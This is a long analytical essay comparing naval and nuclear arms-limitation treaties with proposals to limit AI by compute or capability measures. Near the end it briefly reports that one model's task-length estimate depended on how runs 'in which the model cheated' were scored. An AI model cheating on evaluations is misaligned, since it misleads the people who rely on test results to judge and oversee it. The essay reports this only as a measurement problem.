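A limit in tons also needed an agreed definition of a ship's weight, because navies measured it differently. The treaty used *standard displacement*, the weight of the ship with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Because fuel was left out, a navy with oceans to cross could give its ships long range without using up its allowance. Existing ships kept their old national ratings, which avoided an argument over them.

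The definition of standard displacement did not stop navies from exceeding the limits. Japan's *Myōkō*-class cruisers were roughly a tenth over 10,000 tons. Governments had to tell each other the length, width and draught of each new capital ship and carrier, which gave foreign experts something to check, but there were no inspectors. Standard displacement was still a good unit for a treaty, because a ship's weight was a fairly consistent guide to its fighting power.

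### Why Japan could accept 60%

Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed at least one and a half times the defender's strength. If Japan had 70% of America's strength, an American fleet would have 1.43 times Japan's, slightly too little to attack successfully. At 60%, it would have 1.67 times Japan's, which was enough. Japan's navy therefore expected the ten percentage points in dispute to decide whether it would win or lose a war with America.

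Katō solved this by accepting 60% in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, set out in Article XIX of the treaty. The United States could not improve its bases in the Philippines or Guam, though Hawaii was exempt. Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, but the freeze applied only east of longitude 110°E, so Britain could still build a base at Singapore. Japan accepted the same freeze on several of its outlying islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan).

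An American fleet would have had to cross well over 4,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to the Philippines and then fight without a major dockyard nearby. The freeze needed to reduce the fleet's fighting power by only one-seventh to raise Japan's relative strength from 60% to the 70% its planners had asked for.

Katō also saw a benefit in the ratio itself, because limits would shrink the American fleet as well as his own, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. His bargain is a useful precedent for AI because it paired a ratio of strength with a restriction on how the stronger side could use its advantage. A follower might accept fewer chips if the leader also gave up something specific that made its advantage threatening.

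American negotiators knew roughly how far Tokyo would go because a small codebreaking office, the Black Chamber, was reading its telegrams. At the end of November, Tokyo told its delegates to fall back to 65% if they had to, and as a last resort to 60% with a freeze on Pacific bases. The telegrams probably made Hughes more confident in holding out, but he might have got 60% without them, even though the episode is the classic example of intelligence deciding a negotiation. The U.S. Naval Institute's article says only that the telegrams confirmed what newspapers were already reporting from Tokyo. An early December press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past predicted that Japan's civilian delegates would give way on 70% in the hope of gains elsewhere.

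### The race moves to cruisers

Hughes had wanted to limit the smaller ships too. His proposal would have allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, with 60% of those amounts for Japan. The negotiators could not agree on these limits, so the treaty restricted only the size and guns of each smaller ship. Hughes did not propose a limit on naval aircraft, because commercial planes were too easy to convert to military use.

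Navies soon began building cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because that was the most powerful ship they could build in unlimited numbers. The race was uneven. Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage in the 1920s as the United States and Japan combined, and Congress at first paid for only two of eight large cruisers it had authorised.

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to extend the ratio to smaller ships, but it failed. France and Italy stayed away. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes, and preferred small ones so that it could afford that many. The United States wanted fewer, larger cruisers because it had few bases on the way across the Pacific. Equal tonnage suited neither country unless they also agreed on which kinds of ship to count. Just before the talks began, an American admiral had threatened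 the Japanese with a race backed by "unlimited wealth".

The London Treaty of 1930 succeeded by setting a separate ratio for each class of ship, in tons:

| Class | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (8-inch guns) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (6-inch guns) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
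| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The United States got more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones. Japan got almost exactly the 70% of American tonnage it had wanted overall, but not in heavy cruisers, which the Japanese and American navies both considered essential in a Pacific battle. As a compromise, the United States agreed not to finish its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so in 1935 Japan would have about 72% of the American tonnage in that class.

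The treaty also closed a loophole. The Washington definition of an aircraft carrier excluded ships under 10,000 tons, and in 1929 Japan had started building a smaller carrier, the *Ryūjō*. The new definition, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covered carriers "whatever [their] displacement". Other provisions let the three powers exceed some limits if any other country's shipbuilding threatened them.

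The delay helped to get the treaty signed, but it meant that Japan would be strongest against the United States in about 1935 and weaker every year after that. A new conference was due in 1935, when Japan had the most to lose by extending the agreement.

### Why Japan left

The Washington and London treaties had both left Japan's navy divided. Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, increasingly opposed the limits that the Navy Ministry had accepted. According to a Japan Society review of his later book, Asada considers Katō Tomosaburō, who died in 1923, the navy's last effective leader. After Katō's death, his opponents gathered around Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), who had declared in 1922 that war with America had begun.

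By 1930 Katō Kanji was chief of the General Staff. When the cabinet signed the London Treaty over his objections, he tried to get the emperor to block it, and the navy claimed that the government had infringed the emperor's command of the armed forces, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi was attacked later that year. In 1932 young naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, and over the next two years a new navy minister pushed the treaty's leading supporters into retirement.

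Japan's policy in China changed at the same time. Japan had promised to respect China's independence in the Nine-Power Treaty, part of the Washington settlement. In 1931 its army seized Manchuria, and in 1933 it left the League of Nations after the League condemned the conquest. A fleet just strong enough to defend Japan's home waters looked adequate while Tokyo was cooperating with Washington, but much less so once Japan was acting in China in ways Washington might try to stop. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity campaign, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London treaty and the seizure of Manchuria, and tried from 1933 to win it back.

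Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty. The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits lapsed at the end of 1936. At a last conference in London, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum for the British, American and Japanese navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

Status was clearly one reason Japan rejected the ratio, because officers and much of the press had come to treat 5:5:3 as a ranking of nations. It was probably not the only reason. In talks during 1934, the British suggested a formula that would recognise Japan's equal status while each country announced what it meant to build, and Japan did not take it up. Equal fleets would also have helped Japan more than the others. Britain and the United States had to guard more than one ocean, so a Japanese fleet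 of the same size would have dominated the western Pacific.

Japan's leaders also expected to leave the treaty without serious consequences. Maurer and Maurer argue that Japanese admirals had stopped fearing American shipyards because they doubted that American politicians would pay for the ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's article puts more weight on Roosevelt's early programme of more than a hundred ships, which Congress approved in 1934. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because that programme only brought the US Navy up to its treaty limits. American building therefore threatened Japan's position inside the treaty without convincing its leaders that the United States would win a race outside it.

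Of these causes, domestic politics probably affected the timing most. Katō Tomosaburō's economic and strategic case for limits was still good in 1934, since Japan could not outbuild the United States, but by then few people with influence in the navy were willing to make it.

### Spending, the balance and the risk of war

Historians now generally agree that the system reduced military spending and improved relations between the powers for a time, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article. The three main powers saved money on battleships by scrapping or cancelling 66 capital ships, but they spent part of it on cruisers. After the London Treaty, the Japanese navy also demanded 500 million yen for new construction, and the government, which had signed the treaty partly to save money, had to negotiate the amount down. Some of the savings would have come without the treaties. Maurer (2012)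 describes Winston Churchill, as Britain's finance minister, resisting an expensive naval build-up against Japan, and in 1927 Churchill argued that national finances limited navies more than treaties did. In the 1930s governments came to see shipbuilding as a way out of the Depression, so saving money was no longer a reason to limit it.

The ratio preserved the balance of power for about fourteen years, as its designers intended. The United States did not use its wealth to outbuild Japan, and Japan could not build a fleet to dominate the western Pacific. Japan, the smaller power, benefited because an unlimited race would almost certainly have left it further behind.

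The years after the treaty ended are a fairly close match for the commitment problem. Japan had a head start in new warships, but in July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength at the end of 1941 to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Maurer and Maurer describe the attack on Pearl Harbor as Japan's attempt to use its head start before it lost the advantage. The American oil embargo of 1941 was the more immediate cause, and the war in China lay behind the embargo. But the coming decline in Japan's relative naval strength made the oil crisis much harder to wait out.

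While they lasted, the treaties removed the expected shift in power that had made waiting dangerous for Japan. They did not settle the quarrel over China, or prevent war once Japan wanted things that its neighbours and the United States would not concede. Japan itself ended the treaties, and so brought on the American build-up that Katō Tomosaburō had signed the first one to avoid.

### Did limits handicap the states that kept them?

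Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a well-known history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the treaties were a disaster because they left Guam and the Philippines defenceless and Americans died recapturing them. R Street's case against an AI treaty rests partly on the same view.

Much of the evidence suggests that Congress, rather than the treaties, held back American naval power. The freeze on Pacific bases ended in 1936, but in 1939 the House of Representatives still voted down money to improve Guam's harbour. For most of the period the United States also built less than the treaties allowed, so the limits can hardly have been what was holding it back. Its two largest carriers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, entered service in 1927 and took up about half its carrier allowance, but it did not lay down a ship to use the last of that allowance until 1936.

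The treaty may even have helped navies develop carriers. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* began as battlecruisers that the treaty would have sent for scrap had they not been converted. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, point out that navies had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances, so the rules pushed them towards the ship that came to dominate the Pacific war. The historian John Kuehn argues that the lack of bases and money also made American officers more inventive, for example in designing long-range submarines and working out how to fight across an ocean without island bases. This is plausible, but Japan converted two ships into carriers under the same rules and also became very good at using them, so the limits alone do not explain why one navy adapted better than another.

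The naval limits arguably hurt Britain most. Its armour and heavy-gun makers had so little work during the battleship holiday that much of the industry shrank or closed, and in 1938 the navy had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia. Britain also limited its next battleships to 14-inch guns under a 1936 treaty that Japan refused to sign. A long freeze on AI training could do similar damage to a country's skills and suppliers.

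Once free of the limits, Japan built the *Yamato* and *Musashi*, battleships of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, both of which American carrier aircraft later sank. The ships took money and steel that Japan could have spent on escorts for its merchant ships, which American submarines were sinking in large numbers by 1943.

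## What strategic arms limits achieved when the technology kept improving

Tonnage remained a fair guide to a battleship's strength for as long as the naval treaties lasted. When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, they had no measure as stable. They froze the number of missile launchers just as engineers were learning to build missiles that could each hit several targets.

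### The freeze of 1972

The two governments signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972) in Moscow after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). For five years, neither would start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based missiles able to reach the other country. Each could finish the launchers it had begun, and could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling if it retired an equal number of older launchers.

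| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, at signing | 656 | 740 |
| On submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 38% more launchers than the United States. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* links President Nixon's acceptance of the gap to the American lead in bombers, which the agreement did not limit. The United States also hoped, wrongly in Time's view, that a ceiling would slow the Soviet missile programme.

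Article IV let both sides modernize and replace their missiles. A NATO (1973) paper for the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group noted that the freeze put no significant constraint on the quality of missiles. The agreement also set no limit on how many warheads each missile carried. In 1970, the United States had begun deploying the Minuteman III, which carried up to three warheads and could aim each at a separate target, a capability known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The Soviet Union first deployed such a missile in 1974.

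The freeze thus restricted the weapons the Soviet Union was building fastest but not those the United States was building fastest. Negotiators had discussed banning MIRVs in 1970, but neither side offered terms the other could accept. The American proposal required inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet proposal would have banned production but allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up.

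The text also left a gap on missile size. It banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy". The United States announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its light missiles with the UR-100N, which was considerably larger and carried six warheads.

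### Warheads under a frozen launcher count

The Pentagon published estimates of both sides' strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers. NRDC, an American environmental group that also tracked nuclear arsenals, collected the figures.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union | US warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | 2.3 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 | 3.4 |
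| January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 | 1.8 |
| January 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 | 1.5 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 1.3 |

The American lead grew by half in three years and then shrank quickly, while both sides stayed within the launcher limits. Norris and Cochran, two researchers at the same group, thought the Pentagon's public figures were too low for both countries. Their *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) put the Soviet total at 2,550 at the end of 1972 and 9,997 at the end of 1985.

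Soviet archives show the change most clearly for land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reproduces official Soviet figures by missile type. In 1972 the 1,293 missiles in its table carried one warhead each. In 1985 there were 1,397 missiles, 8% more, but they could carry about 6,100 separately aimed warheads, nearly five times as many.

The United States used its early start to widen its lead in warheads. Once the Soviet Union had the same technology, its more numerous launchers and bigger missiles became much more valuable. A freeze that does not limit quality can therefore favour the technical leader at first and the state with the larger allowance later.

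### What would have counted as equal

The unequal launcher totals angered many in Congress. When Congress approved the freeze in September 1972, Senator Henry Jackson attached a demand that any later treaty not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. Equality was hard to define because the two countries' forces were so different that each could claim to be behind.

Soviet officials could point to the US lead in warheads and bombers, and to British and French submarines. Their American critics pointed to launchers and to *throw-weight*, the load a missile can lift towards its target. Throw-weight measured potential, because a state with large missiles could later fit more warheads to them. Anyone who expected the Soviet Union to master MIRVs soon had good reason to worry about throw-weight in 1972, even though the warhead count still favoured the United States.

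Even the warhead count depended on assumptions. In December 1980 Britain's defence secretary told Parliament that the United States had about 9,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 8,500 (Hansard, 1980). The Pentagon put the Soviet total at 7,000 for the following month. Britain had counted every missile as carrying the largest load known for its type.

President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal totals at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. This formally met Jackson's demand. But the limit of 1,320 was close to what the United States already planned to build, and the deal did not limit throw-weight.

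### From counting launchers to counting warheads

Later agreements moved towards counting the warheads themselves.

| Agreement | Main limits for each side | What it left largely free |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250; at most 820 ICBMs with MIRVs; warheads per missile held at existing levels | Accuracy, total warheads |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers; a ceiling on throw-weight | Accuracy, stored warheads, some bomber weapons |
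| New START (2010) | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Accuracy, stored warheads, short-range weapons |

The US Senate never voted on SALT II, because President Jimmy Carter asked it to delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments mostly observed the limits anyway until 1986. In 1985 the United States took a missile submarine out of service to stay under the ceiling on missiles with multiple warheads.

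Historians disagree about how much these limits restrained the Soviet Union. Podvig found that Soviet planners had aimed for 6,200 to 6,500 land-based warheads since about 1970, and he thinks internal factors such as the cost of converting silos held the programme to that size. Norris and Cochran's deployment figures add up to 818 land-based missiles with MIRVs, two fewer than SALT II allowed. The ceiling may have stopped the Soviet Union from building more, or Soviet negotiators may have chosen a ceiling that fitted their plans. Either way, SALT II made the plan more predictable. American intelligence estimates projected about 10,000 land-based warheads by 1988 if Moscow ignored the treaty.

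SALT II still permitted missiles with ten warheads, which worried American planners. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, a state with single-warhead missiles uses up two missiles for every one it destroys, while one missile with ten warheads can destroy five. Striking first could therefore give a state an advantage, which is one of the conditions under which Powell found that bargaining fails.

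Podvig shows that Americans were wrong to fear, as many did by the late 1970s, that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of US land-based missiles by firing only 210 of its own. In flight tests, the improved Soviet missiles of the time typically landed 350 to 400 metres from their targets, whereas American intelligence had assumed 220 to 280 metres. The Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991. The treaties did not limit accuracy and the two sides did not report it to each other, so Americans had to guess at the quality that mattered most. Their alarm helped to justify a large American build-up.

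START I limited warheads, nineteen years after the launcher freeze. It counted a fixed number of warheads for every missile of a given type, so nobody had to look inside each one. The U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) lists 4,732 Russian warheads on 981 missiles and bombers in January 2005 under this rule. Norris and Cochran put the peak Soviet total at 11,540, in 1989. The two figures use different counting rules, and the collapse of the Soviet Union would have forced large cuts even without a treaty.

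New START went further by counting the warheads on each missile, though it counted every bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) also lists a ceiling of 800 launchers, deployed or not. The warhead limit held up well. Inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but Moscow promised to keep to the caps, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, but not on a large scale.

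### A limit on a shift that had not happened

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day as the freeze, limited missile defences. It was the closest nuclear precedent for preventing an expected power shift.

A missile defence can threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, even though it looks harmless. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and 100 of them would survive a surprise attack. Those 100 deter the attack as long as they can get through. If the attacker could shoot down 100 missiles, the state would have no deterrent left. A state that saw its rival building such a defence would have to add many more missiles or act before the rival finished.

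The treaty limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptor launchers each, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The treaty also banned development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Neither country had a defence that could have stopped a large attack, so neither gave up an existing advantage.

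The bargain still had critics. In *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which prepared replies for the Moscow summit, Kissinger's office expected opponents to say that the treaty left the United States with defences nobody wanted and did nothing about the offensive threat. American negotiators partly shared this worry. They declared that if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, the United States might have grounds to withdraw. The two sides missed that deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

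The treaty also had less effect on offensive weapons than its supporters hoped. One reason for developing MIRVs had been to overwhelm defences, but both countries kept deploying them after agreeing to have almost no defences.

The ABM Treaty survived President Ronald Reagan's plan for space-based defences and a Soviet radar that violated it. Moscow later admitted the violation and took the radar down. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and it did so the following June. He argued that the treaty, made between two rivals, belonged to the Cold War and stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and other states such as North Korea.

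Russia had little ability to respond quickly. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but signed a new treaty on offensive weapons with Bush weeks before it took effect. Russia then abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defences. *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) reported growing agreement in Washington that any new treaty must cover Russia's new types of weapon.

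### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but that Washington let it lapse without replying. In January, Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) had warned that the treaty's expiry would leave the two countries, for the first time since the early 1970s, with neither binding limits on their strategic nuclear forces nor a new agreement under negotiation.

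The Trump administration wants China in the next treaty, but China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses* reports, without naming a source, that the Chinese total could pass 1,000 by 2035.

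A third power makes parity harder to define as well as to negotiate. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, it needs U ≥ R + C. If Russia wants as many as the United States and China together, it needs R ≥ U + C. Both can be true only if China has no warheads. The larger China's arsenal grows, the further at least one of the other two must fall short of matching both rivals combined.

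The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no negotiations on cuts, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes that these three states, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The ban on extra warheads would close the gap left in 1972, when the limits covered launchers but not warheads. But the freeze would hold China at about an eighth of the American total, and China has already rejected talks on much less demanding terms.

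### Why some limits outlasted better technology

The United States and the Soviet Union obeyed the launcher freeze, but within a few years launcher counts no longer reflected the strategic balance. Limits on warheads lasted better because a state no longer gained by fitting more warheads to each missile. The ban on most missile defences also kept working as the technology improved, because it covered better interceptors too. It ended only when one party wanted the defences it prohibited. States could sustain the warhead limits and the defence ban because they restricted something close to the actual danger.

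None of the limits restricted accuracy, which continued to improve, yet the balance stayed fairly stable. This was mainly because both countries could retaliate devastatingly even if they lost their land-based missiles. Podvig cites an American estimate that US bombers alone, or submarines alone, could have destroyed more than 70% of the value of the Soviet economy. When retaliation could be that destructive, a modest gain in quality did little to change what either state could win by force. In Fearon's terms, extra strength changed the odds only slightly.

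AI may lack that cushion, because using AI for AI research could magnify small differences that a treaty does not count. A rival's secure nuclear deterrent would still limit what the country leading in AI could gain by force, unless AI helped that country find the rival's submarines or disable its command systems.

Negotiators would also have much less time to correct a badly chosen limit on AI. The number of warheads on Soviet land-based missiles took thirteen years to grow nearly fivefold while the number of launchers barely changed, and the nuclear powers took nineteen years to move from limiting launchers to limiting warheads. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a threefold gain each year, AI developers would get nearly five times as much from the same computation after about seventeen months.

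## Whether AI parity can be defined: inputs against capabilities

Launcher counts stopped reflecting the nuclear balance because they left out what each missile could do. Negotiators who wanted to limit AI could measure either inputs or capabilities. Input measures count training compute, installed compute, the supply of new chips, or electrical power. Capability measures rate models by their test scores, by indices that combine many tests, or by the length of task they can finish. A treaty needs a unit that inspectors can count, that governments can't easily manipulate, and that tracks each side's power.

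The United States looks dominant over China in AI inputs, but the race looks close when measured by capabilities. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts American AI compute at between 9 and 12 times China's. Most estimates put the best Chinese models only several months behind the best American ones.

### Counting what goes in

Training compute is easy to define for a single model, but it is a poor guide to how good the model is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates models' training compute and scores them on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Grok 3, an American model, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scored 138.7. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came out a month earlier and scored 139.3 with about 1% as much compute, partly because it is a reasoning model, which does extra computation each time it answers.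 By November 2025 Kimi K2 Thinking, also Chinese, had reached 145.1 with almost the same training compute as R1. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on training compute would have banned Grok 3 and allowed the two Chinese models that scored higher.

A treaty would also have to settle what counts as training, because a cap that counted only pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, would miss most of the training compute. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Pre-training falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training, the further training that follows, rises from about 5% to 55%.

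Installed compute is easier to survey, because chips are physical objects and a few companies own most of them. Five American firms held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China's total is much less certain, because Epoch AI (2026) infers it from chip sales and the sales figures are disputed. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000.

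Smuggling makes China's total more uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies about 1.3 million from other sources. China could therefore have had between 1.6 and 2.9 million. A leader with 16 million would have ten times the lower figure but only about five and a half times the higher one.

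Even a careful count of chips depends on the unit. H100-equivalents compare chips only by calculating speed, which Epoch AI considers most accurate for training models. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. The American H200 calculates 32% faster than Huawei's 910C and has 50% more memory bandwidth, so a thousand H200s would count as either 1,320 or 1,500 of the Chinese chips. Countries also don't use every chip they have bought. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running.

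Despite these problems, some American policymakers want to use a compute ratio now. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants officials to approve chip exports to China only while American compute is at least ten times Chinese compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept 8 or 9 to 1. The United States alone would set and measure either parity ratio. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that if officials updated the estimate only once a year, one error could determine a whole year of sales, and the chips would stay in use for years afterwards.

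The supply of new chips gives earlier warning of where the balance is heading. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told Moolenaar's committee that Chinese factories aimed to raise their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, from 20,000 a year to 100,000 within one to two years. But wafers are a crude unit, because American-led controls keep the best chip-making equipment out of China, so its factories get fewer working chips from each wafer.

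Comparisons of electrical power give contradictory results depending on where the power is measured. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which would put it ahead on national totals. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that China lacks the chips to turn the rest into AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data to count only the power that AI chips need, and puts China's share at about 11% of the world total.

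The power use of large data centres is hard to hide, which makes it a useful check on declared chip numbers. A cap on power itself would loosen whenever chips became more efficient, and it would favour whichever side had the better chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Such comparisons are loose. The same commentary gives the American advantage as roughly tenfold, but its chart puts the United States at 77% of capacity and China at 12%, a ratio of a little over six.

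### How far behind is China?

American models lead on nearly all the capability measures, but the size of the lead varies by measure. From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier on Epoch's index by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Around the same time, Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index, the source of the 2.7% lead that the Fudan researchers cited, described the gap as "effectively closed".

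Estimates of the US lead over China diverged again in the autumn. In early October, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of tighter American rules on renting chips.

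A gap in percent and a gap in months measure different things. Bloomberg's 3% gap came from LiveBench, a test on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best American model 83.4. In November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on a composite index by the company Artificial Analysis, 28% below the best American model's 65. The company had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added. Part of the difference is also due to newer American models.

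How far a model appears to lag behind others depends on the tests used. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, but it matched one released eight months earlier on CAISI's suite, which includes tests that are not public. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition maths problems, against 100% for the American GPT-5.5. It scored 44% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

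CAISI combines such results with a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and fits the numbers so that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

On CAISI's published scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro had a 50% chance. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, including maths and cyber operations. That is reasonable, but a government that gave more weight to maths would find a smaller gap.

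The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, lags American models by different amounts in different fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model from six months earlier overall, and one from four months earlier in cyber operations. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found the same four-month lag on short cyber tasks but a lag of nearly seven months on a long simulated attack.

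Analysts also have to choose how to turn a score into months. The blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that models appear at intervals and rarely have identical scores. An analyst can match the follower to the leader's next model above it, to the next one below it, or to a smoothed trend, and each gives a different lag. Epoch AI found that models whose weights anyone can download, many of the best of them Chinese, had trailed closed models by four months and 8 index points since January 2026. The four-month lag is the age of the matching closed model, but the frontier rises by 14 points a year on the same index, according to Epoch AI, so a gain of 8 points would normally take about seven months.

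### How a tenfold gap fits a seven-month lag

A tenfold gap in chips and a seven-month lag in models can both be correct. A follower that reaches the leader's old level later can use any better methods that have become available to it in the meantime. If those methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year, a lag of *L* months cuts it by

g^(L/12).

| Lag | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 16 times a year |
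|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times less compute | 2.5 times less |
| 7 months | 1.9 times less | 5 times less |
| 9 months | 2.3 times less | 8 times less |
| 14 months | 3.6 times less | 25 times less |

A follower that is seven months behind and has a tenth of the leader's chips still has to make up a two- to fivefold shortfall in compute. It can give one project a larger share of its chips, train for longer, or learn from the leader's models through distillation. RAND notes that American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with far fewer chips can keep up by concentrating them on one flagship model, but it will struggle to support as many companies and experiments.

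A treaty that equalised either inputs or capabilities could leave the other unequal. China's models could still lag if it had as many chips as the United States but weaker methods. The United States could also have ten times as many chips as China even if the two countries' models had equal scores.

### Why scores make poor treaty units

An AI system's score can depend heavily on the test conditions, whereas a battleship's weight did not depend on who weighed it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for one model on its set of interactive puzzles, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

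Task length has a similar problem, because estimates depend on how the tests are scored. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. If a treaty had set a limit of 100 hours, whether the United States was breaking it would have depended on the scoring rule.

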